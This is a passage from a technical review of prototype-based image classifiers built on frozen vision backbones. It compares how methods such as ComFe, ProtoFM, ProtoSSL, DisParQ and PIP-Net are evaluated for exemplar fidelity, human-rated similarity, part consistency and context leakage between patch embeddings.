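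The low temperature in ComFe's softmax probably contributes to this. At τ₂ = 0.02, if a prototype's cosine similarity to an image component is 0.2 lower than that of another prototype in its class, it gets about 0.00005 (e⁻¹⁰) times the other's weight. The classification loss moves each prototype roughly in proportion to its weight, so a prototype with very low weights early in training is barely corrected after that. The diversity loss doesn't move it back toward the image components, because it only pushes prototypes apart. Mannix and colleagues also report that ComFe is sensitive to the starting values of its class prototypes.

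Unused prototypes do little harm to accuracy, which barely changed when ComFe had one prototype per class instead of three. But they can make the explanations misleading, because the search for an exemplar always returns the nearest training region, even when the prototype is far from all the data and the cosine similarity is only 0.1. A gallery with three exemplars for each species would therefore contain many images that play no part in any prediction, and a reader might think the model uses three kinds of evidence for each species.

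Listing each prototype's highest cosine similarity and how often it contributes to a prediction would reveal the unused ones, which a developer could then remove. Mannix and colleagues suggest that pruning might also improve ComFe's detection of unfamiliar images. But it would leave most bird species with a single exemplar, which is a limited description of a species whose males and females look different.

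### The dispute over projection

Turbé and colleagues chose not to project each ProtoFM prototype onto a single training patch, and they defend the choice with two theories of how people represent concepts. In one, people remember many individual examples of a concept. In the other, they form an abstract summary that need not match any example. A projected prototype fits neither theory. ProtoFM instead illustrates each prototype with several patches and uses the alignment loss to push each patch toward a clear match with one prototype.

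This argument is about human memory, and a classifier's explanation could be accurate without resembling human memory. The 0.7 example suggests a better reason to avoid projection. Replacing p with e would add the perpendicular part, including any bark or lighting, to what the prototype matches, so the crown prototype would become a prototype for one particular crown in one photograph.

ProtoPNet reduces this damage by first training the backbone to bring patches close to the prototypes, then refitting the class weights after projection. A frozen backbone can't move its patches, so projection will change a prototype considerably unless it is already near real patches.

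An unprojected prototype does not correspond to a specific training case. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the method by Zhu, Fan and colleagues for this, since it forms each prototype by averaging patches and never maps it back to a real example. An average can lie between all its members and resemble none of them closely. This is a serious drawback in medicine, where a doctor may want to look up the earlier case.

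ProtoSSL keeps projection but postpones it until after the prototypes have been learned without labels. Song and colleagues developed it for electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and also tested it on audio. It has four steps:

1. Train an encoder and 1,000 prototypes together on unlabelled ECGs. The loss rewards similar patterns of prototype similarities for two ECGs from the same patient, and a second term keeps the prototypes spread out.
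2. Assign 14 prototypes to each diagnosis in the new task, with no further training.
3. Replace each prototype with the most similar segment from a training ECG that has the assigned diagnosis.
4. Train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the similarities to these real segments.

The assignment in step 2 uses a score for every pair of prototype and diagnosis:

q = (average similarity with the diagnosis − average similarity without it) / standard deviation

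The standard deviation combines the spread within the two groups. A prototype whose similarity averages 0.6 with the diagnosis and 0.4 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1, scores 2.0. One that averages 0.9 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2, scores 0.5 despite its higher similarities. A solver then assigns prototypes to diagnoses to maximize the total score, using each prototype for at most one diagnosis.

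Because the classifier is trained after projection, its weights are already fitted to the real segments. On two of six ECG datasets, ProtoSSL with its encoder and learned prototypes frozen did slightly better than a prototype model trained from scratch with labels, but it did worse on the other four. On PTB-XL, a standard collection of ECGs, its average AUROC was 88.1%, compared with 90.0% for the supervised model. When Song and colleagues finetuned ProtoSSL before projection, it had the highest score on all six datasets.

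These results show that projection can work on frozen features, at least for ECGs. They don't show how much projection reduces performance, because the supervised models in the comparison were projected too. Song and colleagues also applied the clustering method of Zhu and colleagues to frozen embeddings from ECGFounder, a pretrained ECG model, and found the resulting prototypes no better than random ones. This may be due more to ECGFounder's embeddings than to the method, which does well on bird images with DINOv2.

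The dispute matters more the further a prototype is from its nearest training region. At a cosine similarity of 0.98, projection changes little, and the picture is a fair illustration with or without it. At 0.7, a developer must either alter the model or show a picture that is half unrelated to the prototype. Even with projection, the reader can't tell which property of the exemplar produced the match.

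### Whether people see the similarity the model computes

An exemplar explains a match only if a person finds the two regions similar because of roughly the same features the model uses. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) state in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that patches ProtoPNet scores as similar should look similar to people, and vice versa. They tested both directions on ProtoPNets trained on CUB with convolutional backbones.

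In the first experiment, they tried to make a prototype of a bird's head match the bird's stomach. They added noise to the relevant areas of a photograph, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255, and adjusted the noise over 40 steps to raise the prototype's similarity to the stomach and lower its similarity to the head. People could not see the change. In their examples, the model still named the right species, but the explanation matched the bird's stomach to a picture of a head with high similarity.

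Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often this works by attacking the five strongest prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified photographs. At least one of the five moved to a different place in 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training on deliberately perturbed images lowered these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also reduced accuracy by about 20 points. Most neural networks are vulnerable to deliberate noise of this kind, so the result matters mainly where someone has a motive to tamper with an image.

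In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which could happen without an attacker if the photographs came from two sources. The compression is barely visible. The models classified 80% to 82% of test images correctly when these were compressed in the same pattern, but only 45% to 50% of the original test images. In the examples shown, similarities to the top prototypes also dropped sharply, and other prototypes ranked highest instead.

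The models had evidently learned to use the compression, but the exemplars showed heads and wings, so a reader would have no reason to suspect anything else. Compressing random training images from all species largely removed the difference in accuracy, but people can apply this remedy only if they already know about the problem.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies for *HIVE*, with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four candidate classes and had to pick the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The studies hid the class names, and most people can't identify the CUB species by themselves, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

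Besides ProtoPNet, the bird studies covered ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and two heat-map methods, GradCAM and BagNet. The last column covers only photographs the model classified correctly.

| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct class picked from four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
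| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

ProtoPNet's explanations helped participants choose between classes, but less than GradCAM's heat maps did. Participants also accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions. Wrong predictions come with exemplars too, and an exemplar of a bird's head looks plausible beside the head of the bird being classified, even when the species is wrong.

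Participants also rated how similar each matched pair looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was close to zero (0.06). For ProtoPNet, it was −0.25 in one task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the other (p = 0.12). These values suggest only about ten data points, so the ProtoPNet result is too imprecise to rule out a moderate positive relationship.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that people may interpret HIVE's fine-grained rating scale differently, and that its studies hid the similarity scores the model uses. HIVE also kept ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can mislead. In one example, the model responded to background areas around the subject, but the rectangle drawn around those areas also contained the subject.

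In their own study, Davoodi and colleagues outlined only the area where the response exceeded 70%, and asked participants to choose the better of two prototypes instead of rating each one. They compared six part-prototype models, all with a ResNet-18 backbone. Song and colleagues report that the study found ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes, significantly less interpretable than ProtoPNet. If that also holds for heads on frozen backbones, sharing prototypes may make ProtoFM's explanations harder to understand, even though it keeps them short.

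All of these experiments used backbones trained or finetuned for the task. Mannix and colleagues argue that explanations of this kind are only as good as the backbone, and that cosine similarities between DINOv2 embeddings reflect meaning. Freezing the backbone removes one cause of the JPEG failure, because the backbone can't learn to encode compression from the task's labels. But if its embeddings already encode compression, the head can still use it.

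The evaluations of ComFe and ProtoFM don't compare people's similarity ratings with the models' cosine similarities. Turbé and colleagues consider HIVE's protocol inapplicable to their user study, which concerned only part consistency. But they say such protocols would be needed to judge the practical effect of ProtoFM's explanations, for example in a clinic. A direct test for DINOv2 would be to show people pairs of patches with cosine similarities from 0.2 to 0.9 and check whether their ratings rise with the cosine.

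Song and colleagues ran a related test on frozen ECG features, adapting the design by Davoodi and colleagues. Seven final-year medical students judged explanations for 20 ECGs with four diagnoses, without knowing which model had produced each explanation. They accepted 91.4% of ProtoSSL's prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, and 66.4% of those from a model trained from scratch with labels. They found 82.9% of ProtoSSL's matches between prototype and patient convincing, and 67.9% of the other model's.

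The p-value was 0.0156 for both comparisons, the lowest the test can give with seven people, so every student favoured ProtoSSL on both measures. The supervised model was more accurate on this dataset, so better classification did not bring better exemplars. The study included only ECGs that both models had diagnosed correctly, so it didn't test whether the students would also have found ProtoSSL's wrong predictions convincing.

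## Whether a prototype marks the same part in every image

An exemplar shows what a prototype marks in one or a few training photographs, but not whether it marks the same part in other images. Measuring part consistency requires photographs with annotated parts and a rule for deciding whether a prototype has marked one of those parts. The choice of rule affects the results so much that one model below ranks last under one rule and first under another.

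### Purity of the top-ranked patches

Nauta and colleagues introduced a measure called purity with PIP-Net. Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, compute it on CUB in four steps:

1. For each prototype, take the ten test photographs that contain its strongest matches.
2. Scale each photograph to 224 pixels and centre a 32 by 32 pixel window on the best match.
3. For each annotated part, find the share of photographs whose window contains the part's point. Only photographs in which the part is visible count, and left and right versions are the same part.
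4. Take the largest share as the prototype's purity.

Suppose the ten photographs for one prototype give these counts:

| Part | Photographs where it is visible | Windows that contain it | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beak | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Crown | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Nape | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Wing | 10 | 2 | 20% |

The purity is 75%, and the prototype counts as a beak prototype, although more of its windows contain the crown. If a leg were visible in only one of the ten photographs and fell inside that photograph's window, the purity would be 100%.

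The window reaches 16 pixels from its centre in each direction, so a patch on the wing tip, 30 pixels from the point that marks the wing, counts as a miss, while a patch of sky 10 pixels in front of the beak counts as a hit. Several of CUB's 15 points lie close together on the head, so on a small bird one window may contain most of them.

The ten best matches can also be unrepresentative. Suppose a prototype contributes to predictions for 500 photographs, and marks the beak in nine of the top ten but in only 200 of the other 490. Its purity is 90%, but a user would see it on a beak in only 42% of explanations. Within one photograph, the best-matching patch may contribute little to the score if the head averages over all patches, as DINO-QPM does. Turbé and colleagues cite an earlier objection that comparing top patches with fixed boxes does not correctly reflect how a model reaches its decision.

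### Consistency and stability on FunnyBirds

In 2023, Huang and colleagues proposed two further scores for CUB. Their consistency score is the share of prototypes that mark the same part in most images, with a cut-off such as 80%. Their stability score measures how often a prototype still marks the same parts after adding noise too faint for people to see.

Turbé and colleagues avoid the boxes by computing both scores on FunnyBirds, which has exact annotations of five parts. They multiply a prototype's contribution to the class score by its assignment weight at each location. If the product exceeds 0.1 anywhere inside a part, the prototype counts as marking that part.

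| Model | Consistency | Stability | Prototypes per prediction | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIP-Net | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 99% |
| ProtoFM | 0.65 | 0.99 | 6 | 96% |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.55 | 0.99 | 20 | 100% |
| ProtoViT | 0.00 | 0.98 | 504 | 94% |

ProtoFM is well behind PIP-Net in consistency but ahead of the other two models. ProtoViT, a part-prototype model that finetunes a vision transformer, is almost perfectly stable but completely inconsistent. Stability only requires a prototype to mark the same part before and after noise is added to an image, so a prototype that marks a wing in one photograph and a foot in the next can still be stable. This stability test is also much milder than the one by Hoffmann and colleagues, who optimised their noise to move a prototype to another part.

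The threshold of 0.1 can raise or lower the consistency score. A prototype that contributes 4.0 to the class score counts as marking a wing if its assignment weight exceeds 0.025 at a single location there. It could therefore mark all five parts and still pass, because the consistency score only requires it to mark at least one part reliably. A prototype that contributes 0.05 can't pass anywhere. ProtoViT spreads its predictions over about 500 prototypes, so small contributions may partly explain its score of zero. But Turbé and colleagues also observed that its prototypes often landed on different parts of the bird.

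They then trained ProtoFM on FunnyBirds with one loss removed at a time:

| Loss removed | Consistency | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.65 | 95.8% |
| Contrastive | 0.61 | 95.2% |
| Sparsity | 0.58 | 94.6% |
| Assignment | 0.41 | 96.2% |
| Alignment | 0.37 | 96.0% |

Removing the alignment loss, which ties the assignments to the frozen backbone's similarities, almost halved consistency but slightly raised accuracy. Tuning ProtoFM for accuracy alone would slightly favor dropping the two losses that matter most for its parts. The result suggests that DINOv2's similarities are a better guide to parts than the class labels.

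### Agreement with part masks

PartImageNet has outlines for 40 kinds of part, which allow a comparison of whole regions. Pardyl and colleagues used it to evaluate DisParQ, which learns a dictionary (a set shared by all images) of 1,024 prototypes on a frozen DINOv2 without class labels and assigns each location in an image to exactly one of them. (They call the prototypes concepts.)

Their simplest measure, foreground purity, divides the images into small cells. Let C_nj be the number of cells that belong to prototype n and to annotated part j, and N the number of cells on any annotated part. Then

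purity = (1/N) Σ_n max over j of C_nj

If one prototype covers 80 head cells and 20 wing cells, and another covers 10 head cells and 90 wing cells, the purity is (80 + 90)/200 = 85%. Splitting the second prototype into a head prototype and a wing prototype raises purity to 90%. Splitting a prototype can never lower purity, even when it divides one part among dozens of prototypes. With a separate prototype for every region of every image, purity would be 100%, but each prototype would appear only once.

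Two other measures use the overlap between a prototype's region and a part, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

- Locality takes the best overlap that any prototype achieves with a part in each image, and averages over the images that contain the part.
- Consistency requires the same prototype throughout. It averages the overlap between one prototype and one part over all images that contain either, then picks the best prototype for each part. (This is a different calculation from the FunnyBirds score of the same name.)

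Both are then averages over the 40 parts.

Suppose 80 images contain a sail. The best prototype appears on the sail in 50 of them, with an average overlap of 0.6, and also appears in 70 images without a sail. The 100 images with only the sail or only the prototype count as zero, so the prototype's consistency is 0.6 × 50 / 150 = 20%.

DisParQ's consistency on PartImageNet is 16.3%. The measure multiplies several shortfalls together, so this doesn't mean that its prototypes are right in one image out of six. For a prototype that marks sails, the shortfalls are imprecise outlines, sails it misses, and places where it appears without a sail. Consistency can't exceed locality, because locality allows a different prototype in each image. DisParQ's locality is 36.4%, so its consistency is a little under half the maximum its outlines allow.

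The dictionary's size lowers the score further. With 1,024 prototypes for 40 parts, a floppy ear and a pointed muzzle may have separate prototypes, although both belong to the head of a four-legged animal. If eight prototypes each covered an eighth of those heads perfectly, none could score above 12.5%. PartImageNet also labels the heads of birds and four-legged animals as different parts, so a prototype that matched heads in general would lose points.

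When Pardyl and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from 1,024 to 8,192 prototypes, foreground purity rose from 81.5% to 85.5%, but consistency fell from 16.3% to 5.8%. The accuracy of a linear probe on DisParQ's output changed by less than half a point. A purity score is therefore hard to interpret unless the number of prototypes is also reported.

### Retrieving the same part from other images

In a further test, Pardyl and colleagues check whether the prototypes can be used to find the same part in other images. They describe each annotated region by the share of its cells that belongs to each prototype, then rank the regions of all other images by how similar their descriptions are, using cosine similarity. With three prototypes, a sail that is 80% prototype 1 and 20% prototype 2 has the description (0.8, 0.2, 0). Another sail described by (0.6, 0.4, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.94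 to it, while a hull described by (0, 0.1, 0.9) has one of 0.03.

First-rank retrieval is the percentage of regions whose closest match shows the same part. Average precision also depends on the rest of the ranking, and is high only if most regions with the same part rank above the others.

The table compares DisParQ with three other dictionaries (ProtoQuant, PIP-Net and CFM) and with PDiscoFormer, which uses class labels to learn a small fixed set of parts. ProtoQuant assigns patches to entries in a codebook. The ProtoQuant and PIP-Net figures come from the first stage of training, which uses no labels, on the same frozen DINOv2. CFM uses a backbone trained with captions, and its prototypes have names taken from text.

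| Model | Foreground purity | Locality | Consistency | Same part at first rank | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DisParQ | 81.5 | 36.4 | 16.3 | 79.7 | 30.5 |
| ProtoQuant | 82.1 | 18.1 | 7.3 | 79.2 | 22.7 |
| PIP-Net | 68.5 | 30.5 | 10.2 | 66.6 | 27.0 |
| CFM | 54.7 | 22.9 | 12.4 | 31.6 | 16.0 |
| PDiscoFormer, 50 parts | 54.9 | 34.9 | 2.0 | 71.8 | 45.9 |

DisParQ leads ProtoQuant at first rank by half a point, or about 18 of 3,524 regions, which is too small a difference to matter. Its lead in consistency and average precision is much larger, so its prototypes are better at gathering many examples of a part, even though ProtoQuant finds a single good match about as often.

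The first-ranked match is easy to get right, because one similar animal in another photograph is enough. A ranking based only on which parts tend to occur together, such as those of a bird or a boat, would get the first match right 43.9% of the time, and a random ranking would get it right 4.6% of the time.

DisParQ and CFM differ in more than their use of text. CFM was not fitted to PartImageNet, and it used a different backbone, CLIP-DINOiser. When Pardyl and colleagues trained DisParQ on that backbone, its consistency was 13.3%, less than one point above CFM's 12.4%. With the usual backbone, DisParQ's lead shrinks from 3.9 points to about 2 when CFM is allowed 64 prototypes per image instead of 16. These results show that a dictionary can find consistent parts without text, but they are weak evidence that text makes parts worse.

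On CUB, DisParQ's purity by the ten-photograph method was 54.5%, compared with 37.3% for PIP-Net's label-free stage. Nauta and colleagues had reported 92% for PIP-Net with a finetuned convolutional backbone. The two PIP-Net figures aren't comparable because the backbone, training and protocol details all differ, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a frozen transformer gives purer prototypes.

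DisParQ is clearly weak at retrieval on CUB, where its first-ranked result was correct 36.8% of the time, compared with 30.9% for ProtoQuant. Each region in this test is a single cell around an annotated point, so two regions match perfectly if they share a prototype and not at all otherwise. This means that when a DisParQ prototype marks annotated points in two different photographs, they are the same body part only a little more than a third of the time. Confusion between neighbouring points on the head probably accounts for many of the errors. Swaps between left and right may also account for many, because this test appears to count them as errors, although purity does not.

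Average precision on CUB was 9.3%, barely above the 7.1% of a random ranking. The prototypes evidently split each part into many appearances. DisParQ also stores a code for how each region looks. Using this code to order regions that share a prototype raised average precision to 28.1% on CUB and 57.3% on PartImageNet. The features therefore contain more information about parts than the list of prototypes does.

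### A small set of parts learned from class labels

PDiscoFormer ranks last in consistency on PartImageNet but first in average precision. Its 50 parts are shared across all 158 classes, so each one probably appears in many images of unrelated animals and vehicles, which lowers the consistency score. Sharing parts also helps it group most examples of a part under one label.

On CUB, where every image shows a bird, a small set of parts works much better:

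| Measure on CUB | DisParQ | PDiscoFormer, 16 parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purity of the top ten | 54.5% | 40.4% |
| Same part at first rank | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Average precision | 9.3% | 38.6% |
| Error in locating body parts | 9.4% | 2.9% |

For the last row, Pardyl and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts the 15 annotated points from the positions and sizes of the marked regions. The row gives the model's error as a percentage of the image's width. On a 224-pixel image, the average error in locating a body part is about 21 pixels with DisParQ's regions and about 6 with PDiscoFormer's. With four or eight parts, PDiscoFormer also has the higher purity, at 64.3%.

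PDiscoFormer benefited from using 518-pixel images on CUB and from training on PartImageNet data that included the test images with their class labels. But it was trained without part annotations, so its results show that training with class labels can still produce good parts if the model has few parts and its losses keep them compact and distinct. Having few parts limits detail. A single head part for all 200 species can show where the head is, but something else has to identify which features of the head indicate a woodpecker.

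### The backbone and the effect of finetuning

Pardyl and colleagues trained DisParQ on six frozen backbones with the same settings. The table shows PartImageNet results, with one training run per backbone:

| Backbone | Linear-probe accuracy | Foreground purity | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 89.2 | 81.5 | 16.3 |
| DINOv3 | 87.0 | 76.1 | 12.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 86.8 | 69.4 | 10.7 |
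| TIPSv2 | 85.6 | 71.1 | 10.5 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 68.7 | 12.0 |
| CLIP-DINOiser | 79.8 | 60.9 | 13.3 |

DINOv2 leads in all three columns. CLIP-DINOiser, which has the lowest purity and accuracy, comes second in consistency. DINOv3's lower rank is surprising because it matched points between objects slightly better than DINOv2 in tests by Siméoni and colleagues. Those tests used the largest models, though, while the results here are for the Base versions, and DINOv3's larger patches give DisParQ a coarser grid. Most of DisParQ's design experiments used DINOv2, which may also have favoured it.

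Finetuning the backbone instead of freezing it can also make prototypes less consistent in which part they mark. The most direct evidence comes from Pardyl and colleagues, who followed ProtoQuant's own procedure of first finetuning the backbone on class labels. With DINOv2, this raised linear-probe accuracy on PartImageNet from 85.2% to 89.1%, but lowered foreground purity from 82.1% to 61.2%. It also lowered first-rank retrieval from 79.2% to 30.7%, which is worse than the ranking based only on which parts occur together.

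Prototypes can still lose consistency when the backbone is frozen. Training ProtoQuant's codebook together with a classifier on frozen features lowered first-rank retrieval to 62.6% and consistency from 7.3% to 4.8%. PIP-Net's consistency fell from 10.2% to 6.4% in the same way, though its purity on CUB rose from 37.3% to 47.0%. Heads such as ComFe and ProtoFM also learn from class labels, so they could lose consistency for the same reason. Neither Pardyl and colleagues nor Turbé and colleagues measured ComFe, and its parts have not been put through any of these tests.

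### Whether people recognise the part

A test based on annotations can only measure whether a prototype marks the annotated parts. FunnyBirds has labels for five parts, not including the breast, so a prototype that always marked the breast would fail. Turbé and colleagues therefore also checked ProtoFM's prototypes on CUB by eye. For each prototype, they took 50 random photographs in which it contributed to the prediction and calculated the share that fitted the most common category.

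The average share was 86%, and 17 of the 77 prototypes reached 100%, including one that marked the breast. Another prototype, 82% consistent, marked people, and a third marked text such as photographers' signatures, which Turbé and colleagues consider a possible unwanted bias in the dataset. A consistent prototype can thus let people spot a shortcut that they would miss in a mixed one. The 86% is a rough figure because Turbé and colleagues do not state how many people judged the images, and because "human" is a much broader category than "beak".

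Pardyl and colleagues ran a larger study with 120 participants, who compared prototypes from DisParQ, PIP-Net and CFM without knowing which was which. In one task, participants saw a prototype's top-ranked patches and rated their consistency from 1 to 5. In the other, adapted from HIVE, they also saw a new image with four marked regions and chose the one they thought the prototype matched. Random guessing would be right at most 25% of the time.

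Participants chose the correct region 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net and 53% for CFM (51.5% in the more detailed results). The advantage over PIP-Net varied by dataset:

| Dataset | DisParQ | PIP-Net | CFM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUB | 65.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 72.9 | 63.6 | 56.7 |
| PartImageNet | 69.3 | 53.2 | 48.6 |

DisParQ did best on different datasets in the two tasks. Its lead in the consistency ratings was largest on CUB, where it barely helped people choose the right region. On PartImageNet, participants rated all three methods similarly low for consistency, but they chose the right region far more often with DisParQ. People may find a prototype's patches uniform and still be unsure what it will match next, so the region-choice task better shows whether an explanation is useful.

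The statistical tests treat the 120 participants as the sample. The prototypes are also a sample, and the study used only about 21 per method for each task, or seven per dataset. The differences are therefore reliable for those prototypes but less certain for the hundreds or thousands that each model contains. Even for DisParQ, people misjudged almost a third of the matches.

### Splitting a mixed prototype

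If a prototype marks both heads and wings, a developer could delete it, but any class that relies on it would lose evidence. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) describes YoursProtoP, which splits such a prototype into two. The method builds on PIP-Net with a convolutional backbone.

The method first searches for candidates for splitting, so that nobody has to inspect hundreds of prototypes. For each prototype, it links the top patches that have similar embeddings and looks for groups in which every patch is linked to every other. A prototype with at least two separate groups of two or more patches is a candidate. Suppose a prototype's ten top patches form a group of six heads and a group of four wings, and the most similar head and wing have a cosine similarity of 0.3. The dissimilarity between the groups is then 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The method splits the prototypes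 with the highest dissimilarity first.

A user can confirm that the prototype is mixed and sort some patches into the two groups, or accept the automatic grouping. The repair then has three steps:

1. Copy the prototype, along with its weights for every class.
2. Train only the original and the copy, with the rest of the network frozen. The loss is −log p₁ for a head patch and −log p₂ for a wing patch, where p₁ and p₂ are the activations of the two prototypes. For patches that show neither, a penalty applies if either activation exceeds about 0.1.
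3. Reset the class weights of the two prototypes and finetune them for one pass through the data.

PIP-Net's activations at each patch sum to one across all prototypes, so two identical prototypes can each have an activation of at most 0.5. The loss for a head patch therefore starts at 0.69 or more and falls to 0.11 once the first prototype's activation reaches 0.9.

Michalski and colleagues report that the splits make prototypes consistent without reducing accuracy. On FunnyBirds they measure consistency by pattern purity, which is 1/k if the top ten patches show k different combinations of parts. Nine heads and one wing score 0.5, the same as five of each, whereas ordinary purity would give 0.9 and 0.5. Pattern purity therefore penalizes a single stray patch more heavily, but like ordinary purity it covers only the top ten patches.

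The repair leaves the backbone unchanged, so it should suit a head on a frozen transformer, where the equivalent step would be to copy and retrain one prototype vector. But it can only separate parts that the embeddings already distinguish. If DINOv2 places left and right wings in almost the same direction, the search would find one group instead of two, and retraining could barely separate them even if a user sorted the patches by hand. Each split also adds a prototype to the explanation, and a user who keeps splitting will end up with the fragmented dictionary that scores well on purity and poorly on consistency.

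## Whether the marked region is where the evidence lies

A prototype can mark the beak in every photograph even when its score depends on the wing or on the water behind the bird. A patch keeps its position in the grid through every layer of the network, but its embedding can take in information from elsewhere in the image. Tests of part consistency record only the positions of the matching patches, so they cannot detect this.

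### How context enters a patch embedding

Each attention layer adds information from all the patches' vectors to each patch's vector. Suppose an image had only two patches, a head and a wing, and each layer made the new head vector from 90% of the old head vector and 10% of the wing vector, and did the reverse for the wing. The share of the head vector that comes from the wing would grow from 10% after one layer to 47% after the 12 layers of a Base-size network. Real layers mix at rates that depend on what the patches contain, so the true share may be much smaller or larger, and it differs from patch to patch.

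A heat map over patches, such as ComFe's map of class probabilities, therefore shows a vector's position in the image but not which pixels influenced it. The map can look right despite heavy leakage, because the vector for a patch on the wing can encode both the wing and the bird's red crown.

A little leaked information can also be enough to decide a prediction, because ComFe's softmax turns small gaps between cosines into confident class probabilities.

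### Plates, seeds and the bird's head

Mannix and colleagues used k-means to cluster the DINOv2 patch embeddings of two photographs from Food-101. Both show food on a white plate, churros in one and a burger in the other. The surfaces under the plates fell into the same cluster, but the two plates fell into different clusters.

Leakage would produce this result, since the embedding of bare porcelain would then depend on the food next to it. But this is only one pair of photographs, and k-means assigns each patch to the nearest centre even when two centres are almost equally close, so a small difference in lighting or shadow might have put the plates' patches in different clusters.

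ComFe's explanations also vary with the random seed, which sets the head's starting values. With some seeds, ComFe classified Food-101 photographs accurately from background regions. Mannix and colleagues think context leakage from the backbone likely explains this accuracy.

ComFe's loss doesn't specify which patches are background. If the plate's embedding encodes which dish is on it, a head can therefore achieve a low loss by labelling the plate "churros" and the churros "background". The starting values may determine whether the head learns this labelling or the sensible one.

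Like the backbone, ComFe's decoder mixes all the patches, so it could also carry information from the food to the plate. Some dishes may also typically come on particular tableware, in which case the background pixels would be real evidence. On both Food-101 and Oxford Pets, seeds that led ComFe to mark more of the relevant features tended to give better accuracy, but Mannix and colleagues illustrate this with one image per dataset and don't report how strong the tendency is.

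On CUB, ComFe often assigns the bird's head to the background class, yet it classifies 87.6% of the photographs correctly with ViT-S. Leakage could explain this too. If the wing's embedding contains information about the head, the classifier no longer needs the head's own patches.

The finding can also be explained without leakage. Training tends to move parts that look alike across species to the background class, and the plumage on the body may be enough to identify the bird. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring how much the embedding of one part reveals about another.

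### Measuring leakage between parts

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, made this measurement on frozen backbones. They divided each object into parts, took one vector per part, and trained a linear layer on each part's vectors to predict attributes such as wing colour or bill shape. Their score, part specificity, is

PS = accuracy from the matching part − average accuracy from the other parts

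Accuracy here means mean average precision, which is high when images with an attribute rank above images without it. If wing vectors predict wing colour with 40% accuracy and vectors for the other parts predict it with 37%, the specificity is 3 percentage points.

A low score could mean that information leaks between the part vectors, or that the parts are correlated in the objects, as when a black wing usually comes with a black head. Aniraj and colleagues computed the score in two ways to separate these explanations. In late masking, the usual method, the backbone processes the whole image before the patch embeddings inside each part are averaged. Early masking blocks attention between parts in every layer, so a part's vector can depend only on its own patches, and any remaining correlation must come from the objects.

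The table gives part specificity in points for birds (CUB) and for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with attributes such as glasses, hats and moustaches:

| Backbone | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 26.0 |
| DINOv2 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 26.5 |
| DINOv3 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 26.6 |
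| CLIP | 2.5 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 27.2 |

When DINOv2 processes each part of a face in isolation, the matching part predicts an attribute better than the other parts by more than 26 points. With normal attention, this advantage falls to less than 2 points, so the vector for the wrong part predicts the attribute almost as well as the vector for the right part.

Leakage roughly halves DINOv2's specificity on birds, but the advantage is only 6.2 points even without leakage. Much about a bird's head can evidently be predicted from its body, through ordinary correlations in plumage. Both explanations of ComFe's bird's-head result therefore remain plausible, and both may be true.

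Some of the difference between the two arrangements may come from the kind of vector, since late masking averages patch embeddings while early masking reads a separate copy of the class token for each part. The experiment also shows only that a linear layer can extract the leaked information, not whether a prototype head uses it.

Aniraj and colleagues checked whether the part of a chest X-ray that most strongly predicted a finding, such as fluid around the lungs, overlapped the region that radiologists had outlined. With RAD-DINO, the backbone pretrained on X-rays, it did so 53% of the time with late masking and 62% with early masking. Any overlap counted as a success, so these figures may overstate how well the two regions matched.

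### Changing the image outside the box

Another approach is to alter the pixels that an explanation presents as irrelevant and see what happens. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, do this for each test photograph in CUB:

1. Find the prototype with the highest activation, enlarge its similarity map to the size of the photograph, and draw the smallest rectangle that contains all pixels in the top 10%. A user of ProtoPNet sees this box.
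2. Adjust the pixels outside the box over 40 steps to lower the prototype's activation as much as possible. The pixels inside stay the same.
3. Run the model on the altered photograph and compare the results.

If the activation depended only on the pixels in the box, nothing would change. The benchmark has four measures:

- **Activation change** is the relative drop in the prototype's highest activation. A fall from 4.0 to 3.0 counts as 25%.
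- **Location change** is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new boxes. If a 60 by 60 pixel box moves 15 pixels sideways, the boxes share 2,700 pixels and together cover 4,500, so the overlap is 60% and the change is 40%.
- **Rank change** is the increase in the number of prototypes from other classes with a higher activation than this one.
- **Accuracy change** is the loss of classification accuracy in percentage points.

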